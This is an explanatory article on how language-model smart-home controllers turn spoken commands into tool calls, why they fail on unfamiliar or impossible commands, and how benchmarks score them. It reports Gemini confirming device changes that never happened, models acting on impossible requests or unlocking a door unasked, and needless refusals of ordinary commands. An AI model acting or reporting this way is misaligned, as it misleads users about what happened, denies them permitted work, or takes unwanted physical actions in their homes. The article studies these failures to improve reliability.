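# Tool-use reliability under a fixed schema: failures on unfamiliar commands and confidence gates for physical actions

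## From a spoken command to an executed tool call

Tool calling lets a language model operate other software. The model turns a request in ordinary words into a tool call, a structured instruction that names an operation and its arguments, and a separate program executes it. The operation might be a product search in a shop's chatbot, or it could turn a lock, dim a lamp or start the heating in a home.

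Voice control of a home does not require a language model. Assist, the voice assistant of the open-source platform Home Assistant, works from a predetermined list of commands, most of them for controlling devices. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that people can now also connect a language model, in the cloud or on a computer in the house, for more open-ended requests. The model's interpretation of a request is a statistical guess, and a device such as a door lock may act on it. Reliability then depends on how often the guess is wrong, especially for commands unlike those the model learned from, and on whether a confidence score for each guess can show which ones to hold back.

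### A home with four devices

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *TRAIL*, a study of smart-home control by models that run inside the house, describe a home small enough to write out in full:

| Device | Operations | Allowed values | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| front_door.lock | lock, unlock | none needed | locked |
| living_room.thermostat | set_temperature | 16 to 30 °C | 21 °C |
| living_room.light | turn_on, turn_off, set_brightness | brightness 0 to 100 | off |
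| balcony.light | turn_on, turn_off, set_brightness | brightness 0 to 100 | on, brightness 80 |

The table combines a schema with a registry. A fixed tool schema is the closed list of operations, arguments and allowed values that the controller may use. A device registry records which rooms, devices and operations a particular home has, and it fills in the schema for that home. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* describes a schema of about two dozen operations that is not tied to any particular home. One operation sets a lamp's brightness from 0 to 100 and takes the lamp's name or area as an argument, but the name "balcony" can come only from a particular home's registry.

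Suppose someone in this home says "dim the balcony light to 50%". Speech recognition turns this into text, and the controlling software builds a prompt around it. The prompt that Masood and colleagues used lists the only available devices and what each supports, gives their current states, adds the request, and ends with an instruction to output only device calls. This takes a few lines for four devices, but real device registries are much longer. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studied Wactorz, an open-source home-automation framework, with the registries of a real household and a real office. Its device-control prompt includes the site's entire registry and averaged 28,122 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

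The model's answer should be a single call:

```
balcony.light.set_brightness(50)
```

The notation varies between systems. Wactorz uses the format of Home Assistant, in which the same call would look roughly like this:

```
{"domain": "light", "service": "turn_on",
 "entity_id": "light.balcony",
 "service_data": {"brightness_pct": 50}}
```

In this schema, dimming a lamp means turning it on with a brightness value, which is not how anyone would say it. Much of the model's work is translating everyday phrasing into the schema's terms.

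At this point nothing in the house has changed. Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, stresses that the model only creates a data structure describing the call, and another program executes it. That program can inspect the call first. Home Assistant checks the arguments against the tool's declared parameters. If the tool fails, the software returns an error to the model, which may then propose something else; the sample code in the developer documentation allows up to ten such rounds before the final reply. *SmartIntent* (2026), a design for building automation, similarly treats a call as valid only if the device, the action and every value fit what the device's own record declares.

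Such checks reject `balcony.light.set_brightness(150)`, because 150 is out of range, and any call to a bedroom air conditioner that the house does not have. They cannot catch `front_door.lock.unlock()` when the person asked for the door to be locked, because that call is valid. Kasnesis and colleagues make the same point about restricting a model's output to identifiers in the registry, which guarantees a well-formed identifier but not that the controller should have acted at all.

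In the last step, the software sends the instruction to the device, the lamp dims, and the assistant replies. The reply is weak evidence that anything happened. In September 2026, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) recounted complaints from users of Google's smartwatch system that the Gemini assistant had confirmed changes to lights and air conditioners that had not happened. Google said it had fixed the fault. Anyone evaluating a controller should therefore check the device's state after the call rather than rely on the spoken confirmation.

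### What people may say

With whole-number settings, the four-device home allows 223 different calls: 103 for each lamp, 15 for the thermostat and 2 for the lock. Only one unlocks the front door. A builder can print and inspect the whole list.

A fixed schema limits what the software can execute but not what people say to it, so every sentence, however odd, has to lead to one or more of those 223 calls, a question or a refusal. An out-of-distribution command is unlike those the model was trained or tuned on. It can be unfamiliar in its wording, in what it asks for, or in the home it refers to.

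Some commands are difficult only because they use new wording for an action the home supports. For example, "Make the balcony pretty dim, around 20" corresponds to `balcony.light.set_brightness(20)` but doesn't mention a lamp. Masood and colleagues produced many requests like this by having GPT-5 rewrite stiff originals such as "Set the brightness of the light in the kitchen to 20." Some rewrites leave out the appliance, and others also leave out the action and mention only that the kitchen is too bright. Slang is even less direct, as when someone who wants a lower temperature says "the heat has me cooked."

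An unsupported request is one that no operation in the schema can satisfy. A model will have met many sentences like "Turn on the bedroom AC", but this home has no air conditioner or bedroom in its registry. The model should do nothing and tell the person that it can't carry out the request. "Set the balcony light to 150%" is also unsupported because, although the lamp exists, its brightness only goes up to 100%. Setting it to 100% without telling the person would be a guess about what they meant.

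*A changed home or vocabulary.* The registry can change while the user's command stays the same. Suppose a software update renames the lamp's brightness operation to `set_level`. "Dim the balcony light to 50%" now requires `balcony.light.set_level(50)`, and a model that has learned to write `set_brightness` calls an operation that no longer exists. The validity check will catch that error. But if the household installs a second lamp on the balcony and the model keeps choosing the old one, the check will pass the call because it is still valid, even though the command no longer justifies that choice. Kasnesis and colleagues built test requests around a related change by asking at one site for a device that only the other site has, so a sentence with a correct call in the household becomes an unsupported request in the office.

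A command can be unfamiliar in more than one of these ways, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others. Odd phrasing tests whether the model understands the language. The missing air conditioner tests whether it can decline, and the renamed operation tests whether it relies on the current registry or on what it learned in training.

A command can be ambiguous even when the home supports the action. Masood and colleagues count a refusal as the correct answer to "Turn off the light" because there are two lamps. That is debatable, since only the balcony lamp is on and a person standing in the house might well infer which one was meant. The prompt in *MIST* (2026), a project on spoken tool calling for homes, instead instructs the model to list the matching devices and ask which one the person meant, whereas the Wactorz prompt requires an empty list of actions. A product's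 conventions can also change. According to Android Central's *March builds on Google Home automations, expands Nest's Yale Lock support*, Google changed Gemini so that "turn off the kitchen" affects only the lights, where it had previously affected every smart plug in the room. Test writers have to decide what counts as correct in such cases before scoring.

### Right and wrong outcomes

Once the right answer is settled, a controller's response to a single command falls under one of four headings.

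| Outcome | Command | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | "dim the balcony light to 50%" | the balcony lamp goes to 50 |
| Wrong action | "dim the balcony light to 50%" | the living-room lamp goes to 50 |
| Needless refusal | "dim the balcony light to 50%" | nothing happens |
| Right refusal | "turn on the bedroom AC" | nothing happens, and the assistant explains why |

The wrong action in the table is a substitution, in which the controller carries out a valid operation on a real device that is not the one the person asked for. Over-actuation means issuing at least one tool call when none was warranted. A controller that answers the bedroom-AC request by changing the living-room thermostat makes both errors. Asking a question counts as not acting, for the moment. It is the right response to an ambiguous command but a small nuisance after a clear one. Prakash builds this option into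 the schema by giving the model a tool whose only function is to ask the user a clarifying question.

Some requests contain several commands. If the thermostat is at 21, "Turn on the living room light at 40 and make it 2 degrees cooler" needs two calls, one to set the lamp to 40 and one to set the thermostat to 19. Masood and colleagues mark the whole request wrong if either part is wrong. Kasnesis and colleagues also count extra actions as failures. A controller that dims the right lamp but also switches on another has failed, because they consider an unwanted action in a house worse than no action.

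A controller that refuses every command never takes a wrong action, but it is useless. A fair evaluation needs to measure both how often the controller acts correctly when it should act and how often it holds back when it should not act. A single accuracy percentage can hide a very poor result on either measure.

Wrong actions also differ in how much harm they do and how easily they can be undone. If the wrong lamp comes on, the person sees it and corrects it with a second command. If the front door is wrongly unlocked, people upstairs may not hear it, and the door may stay unlocked until morning. Locking it then does not undo whatever happened in the night. A single wrong argument could also unlock several doors, because Home Assistant's *Unlock lock* allows one action to target a whole floor. The platform does not let voice commands reach a device until the owner has deliberately exposed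 it to the assistant, and Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* gives inadvertent control of locks and garage doors as the reason.

The difference depends more on the operation than on the device. Doing nothing when in doubt is a sound rule for unlocking a front door but a doubtful one for locking it. Wrongly locking the door is mostly an annoyance, unless someone is outside without a key. But if a person says "good night, secure the front door" while it is unlocked and goes upstairs without waiting for the reply, a needless refusal leaves the house open, just as a wrong unlock would.

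### Scores and thresholds

Software needs a numerical measure of doubt before it can act on it. A language model writes a call one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Many confidence scores are calculated from these probabilities, which need careful interpretation. In a call to turn off a lamp, most of the text is nearly forced. For example, only `.light` can follow `balcony` in this home. If the command is "turn off the light", the real choice comes at the start, between `balcony` and `living_room`. A high probability at that point means that the text is a likely continuation of the prompt, not necessarily that the person wanted that lamp.

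A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely a proposed call is to be right. It can come from token probabilities or from a decision model. A decision model, also called a System One model, returns probabilities over a supplied list of options instead of writing text. Masood and colleagues use one to select a room, then a device, then an operation. A confidence gate is a rule that executes a call only if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise asks the user, passes the case on or refuses.

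In a hypothetical example, a controller proposes 100 tool calls. It gives 60 of them a confidence score of 0.95, and 57 of those are correct. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.60, and 24 of those are correct. Without a gate, 19 of the 100 actions are wrong. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 allows only the 60 high-scoring calls, 3 of which are wrong. Its coverage, the share of commands allowed, is 60%, and its risk, the share of allowed commands that are wrong, is 5%. The gate blocks 16 wrong actions and 24 correct ones.

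These scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes. Of the calls scored 0.95, 95% are right, and of those scored 0.60, 60% are. The scores also discriminate, meaning that right calls tend to score higher than wrong ones. Their AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores can have either property without the other. If the controller had reported 0.99 instead of 0.95 and 0.90 instead of 0.60, the ranking of the calls and therefore the discrimination would be the same, but every call, including all 19 errors, would pass the threshold of 0.9. If it had reported 0.81 for every call, the scores would match the overall success rate exactly, but no threshold could separate right calls from wrong ones.

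A confidence score's calibration depends on the set of commands used to measure it. A controller that is right 95% of the time at a score of 0.95 on familiar phrasing may be right far less often at the same score when it meets slang or a newly furnished house. The average also doesn't show which calls are wrong. Three errors that pass the gate could switch the wrong lamps or unlock three doors.

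## How controllers get commands wrong, and why

### Seven requests, three small models

Masood and colleagues gave seven requests to three language models in the four-device home. The models were the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in 2024, which are small enough to run inside a house. Calls are paraphrased in the table where their exact form doesn't matter.

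| Request | Right answer | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dim the balcony light to 50%" | balcony lamp to 50 | right | right | right |
| "make it a bit warmer" (21 °C now) | thermostat to 22 | thermostat to 24 | right | right |
| "turn on the bedroom AC" | refuse | thermostat to 24 | thermostat to 26 | `bedroom.AC.on()` |
| "turn off the light" | refuse | living-room lamp off | living-room lamp off | living-room lamp off |
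| "set the balcony light to 150%" | refuse | brightness 150 | brightness 120, with a syntax error | brightness 100 |
| "turn on the living room light at 40 and make it 2 degrees cooler" | lamp to 40, thermostat to 19 | lamp on, thermostat to 20, no comma between calls | lamp on, thermostat to 18 | lamp on, thermostat to 19 |
| "good night, secure the front door" | `front_door.lock.lock()` | `lock(front_door)` | `front_door.lock()` | `front_door.lock.unlock()`, then `front_door.lock.lock()` |

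Five of the 21 answers are right. Builders can usefully sort the other 16 by whether a check against the schema and registry would stop them.

| Kind of error | Answers | Example | Does a validity check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid call (bad form, absent device or value out of range) | 6 | `bedroom.AC.on()` | Yes |
| Wrong or missing value | 4 | the lamp comes on, but not at 40 | No |
| Guess at an ambiguous request | 3 | one of two lamps goes off | No |
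| Substitution | 2 | the thermostat changes instead of the AC | No |
| Extra action | 1 | the door unlocks before it locks | No |
| Needless refusal | 0 | nothing happens after a clear command | No, there is no call to check |

On seven requests, the 1.5B model made three invalid calls and three valid but wrong ones, while the 7B model made one invalid call and four valid but wrong ones. Seven requests are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can get better at writing valid calls without getting much better at choosing the right ones.

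On the lock request, for example, the two smaller models evidently chose the right action but wrote it in the wrong form. A validity check would reject both answers and leave the door locked, as it already was. The 7B model wrote two valid calls, the first of which unlocks the door. If both run in order, the door is briefly unlocked and then locked again. If the second fails, because the battery is low or the bolt misses its plate, the door stays unlocked.

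Some of the other failures occurred because the prompt offered no way to refuse, even though refusing was the right answer to three of the seven requests. All nine answers to those three requests were wrong, but this is little evidence about whether the models could have recognised an impossible request. The lack of a refusal option does not explain the remaining seven errors.

### Nine models in a household and an office

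Kasnesis and colleagues gave their models a way to refuse. The Wactorz prompt includes an instruction to return an empty list if no device matches, an example in which someone asks for a television that the site doesn't have, and the warning "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing."

They ran nine models on 116 device commands for the two real installations. Seven models ran locally (three sizes of Qwen3.5 and four of Google's Gemma4), and two ran in the cloud (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5). Of the commands, 77 were feasible and 39 were impossible because the site had no such device. The impossible commands included requests for the other site's devices and requests that used a plausible name for something absent. An answer counted as correct only if its set of actions exactly matched the expected set. Each model answered each command once, at temperature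 0, so it always picked the most probable next token.

The study reports overall accuracy and a breakdown by type of request. These figures determine most of the counts below, but for three models they give only a narrow range.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Feasible requests done right (of 77) | Impossible requests acted on (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% | 59 | 26 |
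| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 56.0% | 60 | 34 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 81.9% | 62–66 | 6–10 |
| Gemma4 12B | 95.7% | 73–74 | 1–2 |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.8% | 71–72 | 0–1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.1% | 69 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.1% | 76 | 0 |

Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B have similar overall accuracy, with Gemma4 E2B ahead, but they fail in opposite ways. Gemma4 E2B acted on 87.2% of the requests for absent devices. Qwen3.5 4B never did, but it returned an empty list for 72.7% of the feasible requests and was right on 20 of the 21 it attempted. A household would soon stop using Qwen3.5 4B, whereas Gemma4 E2B would seem to work well until someone asked for a device that wasn't there.

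Qwen3.5 0.8B, the smallest model, returned the same empty list for all 116 commands. This gave it a perfect refusal record and a third of the marks, though it showed no sign of having recognised anything.

A model's size doesn't determine which way it will fail. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 2B model acted too readily and the 4B model hardly acted at all. Comparisons between the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families are harder to interpret because only the Gemma4 models had been trained to tolerate the numerical compression used to run the models locally.

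Claude Sonnet 5 missed one of 116 commands, and Gemma4 12B, running locally, missed five. Small models' failures therefore don't show that the task itself is infeasible. But the test included only 39 impossible requests, too few to establish a low error rate on them. A model that wrongly acted on 5% of such requests would still handle all 39 correctly about one time in seven. The study also covers only two buildings, and the researchers wrote the answer key themselves.

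Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the system live in one of the buildings. A person judged whether the requested effect had happened, whether anything else had moved, and whether the reply was true. Of 26 direct commands, the configuration that sent every step to the hosted frontier model got 25 right, and the two that handled such commands locally each got 24.

The live test also included rules and schedules, where the all-hosted configuration made the most conspicuous mistake. Asked "when the livingroom door opens turn on the lights there", it switched on every light in the house. The house has no door sensor, as the local configurations correctly reported. In the offline test of device commands, the same hosted model had never acted on an impossible request. But in a separate offline test of planning automations, it declined only one of five requests that the site couldn't support. Five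 cases are few, but they suggest that a model that rejects impossible direct commands may not reject impossible conditional ones.

### Restricting the output to valid calls

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for a model to name devices that don't exist. At each step of generation, the software removes every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

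This would have repaired both malformed lock calls. It also works well for other errors of form. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, a 2026 paper, gives examples in which the method corrected invented function names and answers written as prose. In the cases that remained wrong, the output fitted the schema but contained the wrong argument value.

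When a request is impossible, the same procedure can turn a harmless error into a real action. Suppose a model answering "turn on the bedroom AC" gives a probability of 0.80 to starting its answer with `bedroom`, 0.12 to `living_room`, 0.03 to `balcony` and 0.05 to a refusal. The home has no bedroom, so the software removes the first option. After rescaling, `living_room` has 0.60, the refusal 0.25 and `balcony` 0.15, so the most probable answer now targets a real device in the living room. Without the restriction, the model would have written a call to a nonexistent air conditioner, and the validity check would have stopped it.

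*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, makes the same distinction. Constraints helped when they removed syntax errors without interfering with the model's search for an answer, and hurt when they turned visible failures into wrong decisions in a valid format.

In the Wactorz test, restricting calls to valid device names would not have blocked most of the wrong ones. The nine models made 70 calls in response to impossible requests, and 53 of them (76%) already named a device in the site's registry. For the other 17, the restriction would have forced the model to choose a real device unless an empty list was still allowed. At least 60 of the 70 calls came from Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 2B, so the 76% mostly describes two small models.

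Allowing a refusal is necessary but not enough. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 200 requests in English and Korean. Each request appeared once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with that tool missing. Lee compared unrestricted answers with answers restricted to the ten tool names plus "None".

The restriction improved the choice of tool in all six combinations of model and language, but it reduced correct refusals in four of them and clearly increased them in none. In the worst case, the smallest model in English, correct refusals fell from 65.0% to 35.5%. About a fifth of that loss came from cutting the answer off after one line, and the rest from the list of permitted names. The restriction also produced 698 correct refusals that were missing without it, but 545 of those replaced outputs with no readable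 answer, so in those cases it made the output readable without improving the decision.

Schema constraints help less with larger or better-trained models that already write valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used public test of tool calls. These models' output was already valid every time, and adding a schema constraint changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

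A builder should still use the restriction, since it adds little overhead and removes a class of error, but should measure its effect on refusals separately.

### Names learned in training

One proposed cause is that models rely too much on the names of functions and parameters and too little on their descriptions. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* by replacing the names with random strings and leaving the descriptions intact. For a home controller, this would mean renaming `set_brightness` to `x7Qb2` while still describing it as the operation that sets a lamp's brightness.

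Masking both the function names and the parameter names reduced the number of correct answers from xLAM, a tool-calling model, from 187 to 133 on 294 test cases. Masking only the function names reduced it to 174, and masking only the parameter names reduced it to 148. Nothing else changed, so the names must have caused the drop. Most of the new errors were needless refusals, which rose from 37 to 70. Choices of the wrong function rose from 7 to 21.

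The researchers then trained their own model, Hammer, with random names in about a third of its examples, so it had to learn from the descriptions. With the same masking, Hammer's correct answers fell from 228 to 212.

Random strings are a harsher test than any real software update, but Masood and colleagues found a similar weakness with realistic names. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on one style of device call, then tested it on homes that used other styles, such as `set_level` instead of `set_brightness`. It got 60.0% of those requests exactly right, compared with 89.7% on familiar homes and phrasing.

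The intervention also works in the other direction. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) renamed the tools to suit the model. They had each model propose 32 names from a tool's description, then chose the name with the most near-identical variants among them. Calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell by 80%. The rate at which the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 recognized that no suitable tool existed rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. The gains weren't universal, and one Qwen model got slightly worse at requests that needed several tools.

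These experiments show that reliance on names causes errors, at least in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. A builder can therefore show the model familiar names and translate its answer into the device's own names afterwards. But unfamiliar names can't explain why a Qwen2.5 model unlocked the door in response to "good night", since `lock` and `unlock` are very familiar names.

### Training and scoring that reward an answer

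A second explanation is that models act on impossible requests because their training rewarded them for attempting an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about written answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a command is equally likely to mean either of two lamps, a guess earns half a mark on average under this scoring and a clarifying question earns nothing. A model tuned to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

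The argument is sound for that kind of scoring, but it doesn't show how much the scoring contributes to tool-calling errors. The closest controlled evidence is about training examples. Lin and colleagues trained Hammer with and without 7,500 examples from which they had removed the correct function, so the right response was to call nothing. When tested on 1,115 requests that no available function could satisfy, the model made a call on 1,099 without those examples in its training and on 370 with them.

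This also raised needless refusals from none to 35 among nearly 2,500 feasible requests. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, more training on refusals kept making the model better at declining but worse at calling the right function. The best balance came when about 10% of the training examples required no call, though the researchers warn that the figure may differ for other models and data.

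Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on rewards for its results, can make the problem much worse. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tool-use tasks. They then gave it requests that each required a particular tool, but withheld that tool. Another language model judged whether the trained model had invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

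| Training | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Rewarded for tool use, no written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Rewarded for tool use, with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |

The figures are the shares of requests the model got wrong. Over the same training, its score on a separate test of ordinary tool calling rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a builder who looked only at that score would have thought the last model was an improvement.

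However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding guesses. Both kinds of training used the same reward, and most of the increase in errors appeared only when the model had to write out its reasoning first. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the error rates. Yin and colleagues therefore associate the effect mainly with reasoning. To test the guessing explanation, someone would have to change only the reward for a correct refusal.

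Their tests of the newer Qwen3 models are more relevant to a home, because a house almost always has some other device that the model could wrongly use. With its reasoning mode off, the 8-billion-parameter version went wrong on 4.1% of requests when it had no tools, but on 36.2% when it had an irrelevant one.

The evidence shows that training can cause over-actuation and that examples of correct refusal reduce it. Scoring that rewards guesses plausibly contributes too, but nobody has yet separated its effect on tool calls from those of the other causes. Neither experiment explains Gemma4 E2B's 87.2%, because Kasnesis and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training.

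### Long device lists

When the Wactorz prompt includes the whole registry, the model has to find one lamp among many pages of device names. Research on general tool catalogues suggests this could make it less reliable. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites earlier work in which performance fell by 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites studies that found losses from larger catalogues and also from adding tools with similar meanings. Similarity may matter more than size in a home, where a registry can contain a dozen lamps that differ only in name and room.

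Shortening the list doesn't always help, though. *TRACER* (2026) describes a method that picks out a few relevant tools before the model chooses. On its main test, three of four models did better when shown 5 of the 128 tools than when shown all of them, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 percentage points. But on a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list. A filter can leave out the tool that the task needs.

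The evidence from homes is weaker still. Masood and colleagues enlarged some of their simulated homes to about 300, 600 or 1,000 operations without changing the requests. Their trained Qwen3.5 model still got 95.0% of these requests right, its best result in any part of that stress test. Kasnesis and colleagues suggest that the registry's length may be why Qwen3.5 0.8B returned only empty lists, but they never varied that length and can't separate its effect from the difficulty of producing an exact device name. Claude Sonnet 5 made one error in 116 with the same registries in its prompt.

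Long lists are therefore known to cause problems for some models and catalogues, but they have not been shown to cause the errors in these homes. An easy test would be to run the same commands with the full registry and then with only the relevant room, and compare the errors.

### Requests that leave something out

Some errors would remain even with perfect training. If two lamps are on and a person says only "turn off the light", with nothing else to indicate which one, a model that has to choose will be wrong half the time. The controller can find out which lamp the person means only by asking or from another source, such as a sensor that shows which room the person is in.

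Ambiguity alone does not explain some errors, however. In the four-device home, all three Qwen2.5 models turned off the living-room lamp, which was already off. The prompt gave the lamps' states, which were enough to show that the other lamp was the better guess.

In the Wactorz results, Claude Haiku 4.5 made six of its eight errors on requests that identified a device by its location or by a description such as "the lamp on the small table". Claude Sonnet 5 got all 13 requests of that kind right, so the requests contained enough information and the weaker model failed to use it.

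Errors are harder to judge when the command leaves out a value. For "make it a bit warmer", the answer key gives 22 °C, the smallest Qwen2.5 model output 24, and Masood and colleagues' own system output 26. The five-degree increase to 26 is hard to call "a bit", but nothing in the request makes 22 right and 23 wrong. A test that accepts only one number will count some reasonable answers as errors.

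Models also tend not to reveal when they have filled in missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined written answers to questions that didn't specify what they referred to. When the models answered such questions instead of asking for clarification, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of 471 answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. Wrong answers to these questions expressed doubt about as often as wrong answers to fully specified ones, so the wording gave little warning of a guess. A tool call gives even less, because `living_room.light.turn_off()` looks the same whether the person named the lamp or the model picked it.

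## Testing a controller on commands it has not seen

A test made only of commands the home supports would have missed many of these errors, such as Gemma4 E2B's responses to requests for absent devices. The test also has to include commands the home can't carry out, commands with unfamiliar wording, and homes that have changed since the model's training.

### Writing the commands and the answer key

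A builder can start testing the four-device home from the printed list of 223 calls. The test should cover every operation on every device, with values at both ends of each range, but testing every brightness from 0 to 100 would add little. For each chosen call, the builder writes one plain command and several rewordings. The builder then adds unsupported and ambiguous commands, and finally changes the home while keeping the wording of the commands the same.

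| Command | Home | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "dim the balcony light to 50%" | as listed | `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` |
| "bit harsh out on the balcony, make it 50" | as listed | `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` |
| "dim the garage light to 50%" | as listed | refuse |
| "dim the light to 50%" | both lamps are on | ask which lamp |
| "dim the balcony light to 50%" | the balcony lamp has no dimmer | refuse |
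| "dim the balcony light to 50%" | the balcony has two lamps | ask which lamp |
| "dim the balcony light to 50%" | the operation is now called `set_level` | `balcony.light.set_level(50)` |

Four of the seven rows contain the same sentence but each has a different right answer, so a controller that relies on the sentence alone can get only one of them right.

The builder therefore has to derive the answer key from the registry and the devices' current states, and derive it again after each rewording. Suppose a living room has an air conditioner but no fan. "Turn on the living-room fan" is an unsupported request. If someone rewords it as "it's stuffy in the living room", turning on the air conditioner becomes a sensible response, but it will be scored as wrong if the key still lists a refusal.

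Some vague commands have several good answers. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026), a study of a home assistant built on a small Llama model, required an exact match only for direct commands. For the others, a larger language model judged whether the result suited the request, so either the robot vacuum or the air purifier could count as a correct response to "the living room is dusty". The judge agreed closely with human raters on 48 examples, although the raters were members of the research team. This is a reasonable way to score commands about comfort and lighting, but a written list of acceptable answers is safer for locks.

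The scoring should also penalise extra actions, as Masood and Kasnesis and their colleagues do. The automatic scoring in *Speaking to the Edge*, Hewitt's (2026) doctoral thesis on local voice control, did not penalise them, so a controller that dimmed the right lamp and also unlocked the front door would pass.

A controller has to handle 59 impossible requests without an error before a builder can be 95% confident that it wrongly acts on fewer than 5% of such requests. For a limit of 1%, it has to handle 299. Ten rewordings of the same request provide less evidence than ten separate requests, because a model that fails on one rewording is likely to fail on the others.

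### HomeBench and the controller that always refuses

In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built the test set that much of the later work relies on. They simulated 100 homes with up to twelve kinds of room and at least 47 devices each. A program listed possible device calls and impossible ones, which involved devices or functions the home lacked. GPT-3.5 turned both into sentences such as "Set the brightness of the light on the balcony to 50." They checked a tenth of the sentences from each home. The full dataset has more than 170,000 instructions, including 17,366 for testing.

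| Type of instruction | Number in the test set |
|---|---|
| One action, possible | 6,187 |
| One action, impossible | 6,765 |
| Several actions, all possible | 245 |
| Several actions, all impossible | 97 |
| Several actions, some of them impossible | 4,072 |

A controller that refused every part of every request would get all 6,862 wholly impossible instructions right and score 39.5%. Li and colleagues tested 13 language models without worked examples, and ten scored lower.

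| Controller | Possible single actions done right | Impossible single actions refused | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1% | 39.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 79.1% | 48.1% |
| o3-mini, with worked examples | 83.8% | 88.4% | 74.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 carries out most ordinary commands but also acts on most impossible ones, so it scores only 1.7 points more than a controller that does nothing. The overall score doesn't show either behavior. These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any test with a large share of impossible requests.

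Hewitt ran the same 390 commands in three homes, one of which had six lights and no other devices. Most of the commands asked for something the lights-only home lacked. Google's Gemma3 12B, shown two worked examples, got 99.2% right in that home and 63.3% in a home with 24 devices. Its answers in the lights-only home averaged 2.3 tokens, just long enough for the empty pair of braces that meant a refusal.

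The prompt had a large effect on this score. Without worked examples, Gemma3 12B got 98.5% right in the lights-only home. When Hewitt removed the line that told it what to return if no device was relevant, the score fell to 20.8%. In the 24-device home, the same change lowered the score only from 79.5% to 76.9%, so a builder who tested only that home would have thought the line hardly mattered.

A fault can look like a safety improvement. Li and colleagues tried to shorten the prompt by including only the rooms that seemed most relevant to each request. For about three quarters of single-device instructions, the selected rooms contained none of the device information the model needed. The model scored lower on possible instructions but higher on impossible ones, because it rejects instructions for devices that are missing from its prompt.

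Two other HomeBench results depend on the scoring. HomeBench highlights that GPT-4o, without examples, got 0% of the multi-part requests right when every part was impossible. On a second measure, which gives credit for each part, it scored 55.2%. These scores are consistent with GPT-4o refusing once when the answer key expected one refusal per part, a difference a household wouldn't notice. With examples to copy, GPT-4o rose to 61.9%.

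In the second case, GPT-4o was given examples and made 1,593 errors on possible single actions, 668 of them in format, such as writing `set_mode("fan_only")` where the answer key has no quotation marks. If those answers had no other errors, counting them as correct would raise its score from 74.3% to 85.1%. A builder should let the real software parse each call, then compare the resulting device actions with the expected ones.

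### New wording in familiar homes

HomeBench instructions nearly always name the room, the device and the value. Masood and colleagues adapted them in November 2026 to make Trek-Base, which has 15,476 test requests in the same 100 homes. They left 22.5% of the requests unchanged and had GPT-5 rewrite the rest in three styles. "Explicit" requests are colloquial but complete, "implied device" requests leave out the appliance, and "goal only" requests describe a wish or a complaint. They then dropped 1,310 requests with inconsistent answer keys and scored systems on the remaining 14,166.

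They compared their own system, Trail, with a Qwen3.5-4B model that writes out the call. Trail uses a decision model, also a version of Qwen3.5-4B, to choose from the home's list of rooms, devices and operations. They tested the model that writes out the call both with a prompt alone and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

| Wording | Trail | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | Qwen3.5-4B, prompt only |
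|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| Explicit | 88.5% | 91.3% | 42.4% |
| Implied device | 81.7% | 86.5% | 44.2% |
| Goal only | 70.3% | 77.1% | 19.6% |
| All | 86.2% | 89.7% | 49.5% |

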